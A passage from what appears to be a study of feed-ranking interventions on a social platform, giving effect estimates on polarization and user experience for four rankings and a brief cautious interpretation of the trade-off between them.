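| Moves constructive posts up and toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Replaces political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
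| Replaces political posts with ones that both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Adds news from reliable sources | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Adding news reduced polarization slightly more than moving constructive posts up and toxic posts down, so a platform that measured only polarization would choose to add news. If the platform also asked about people's experience, it would probably choose the other ranking, which showed no clear harm to experience. The study is too small to establish that either ranking is better than the other.
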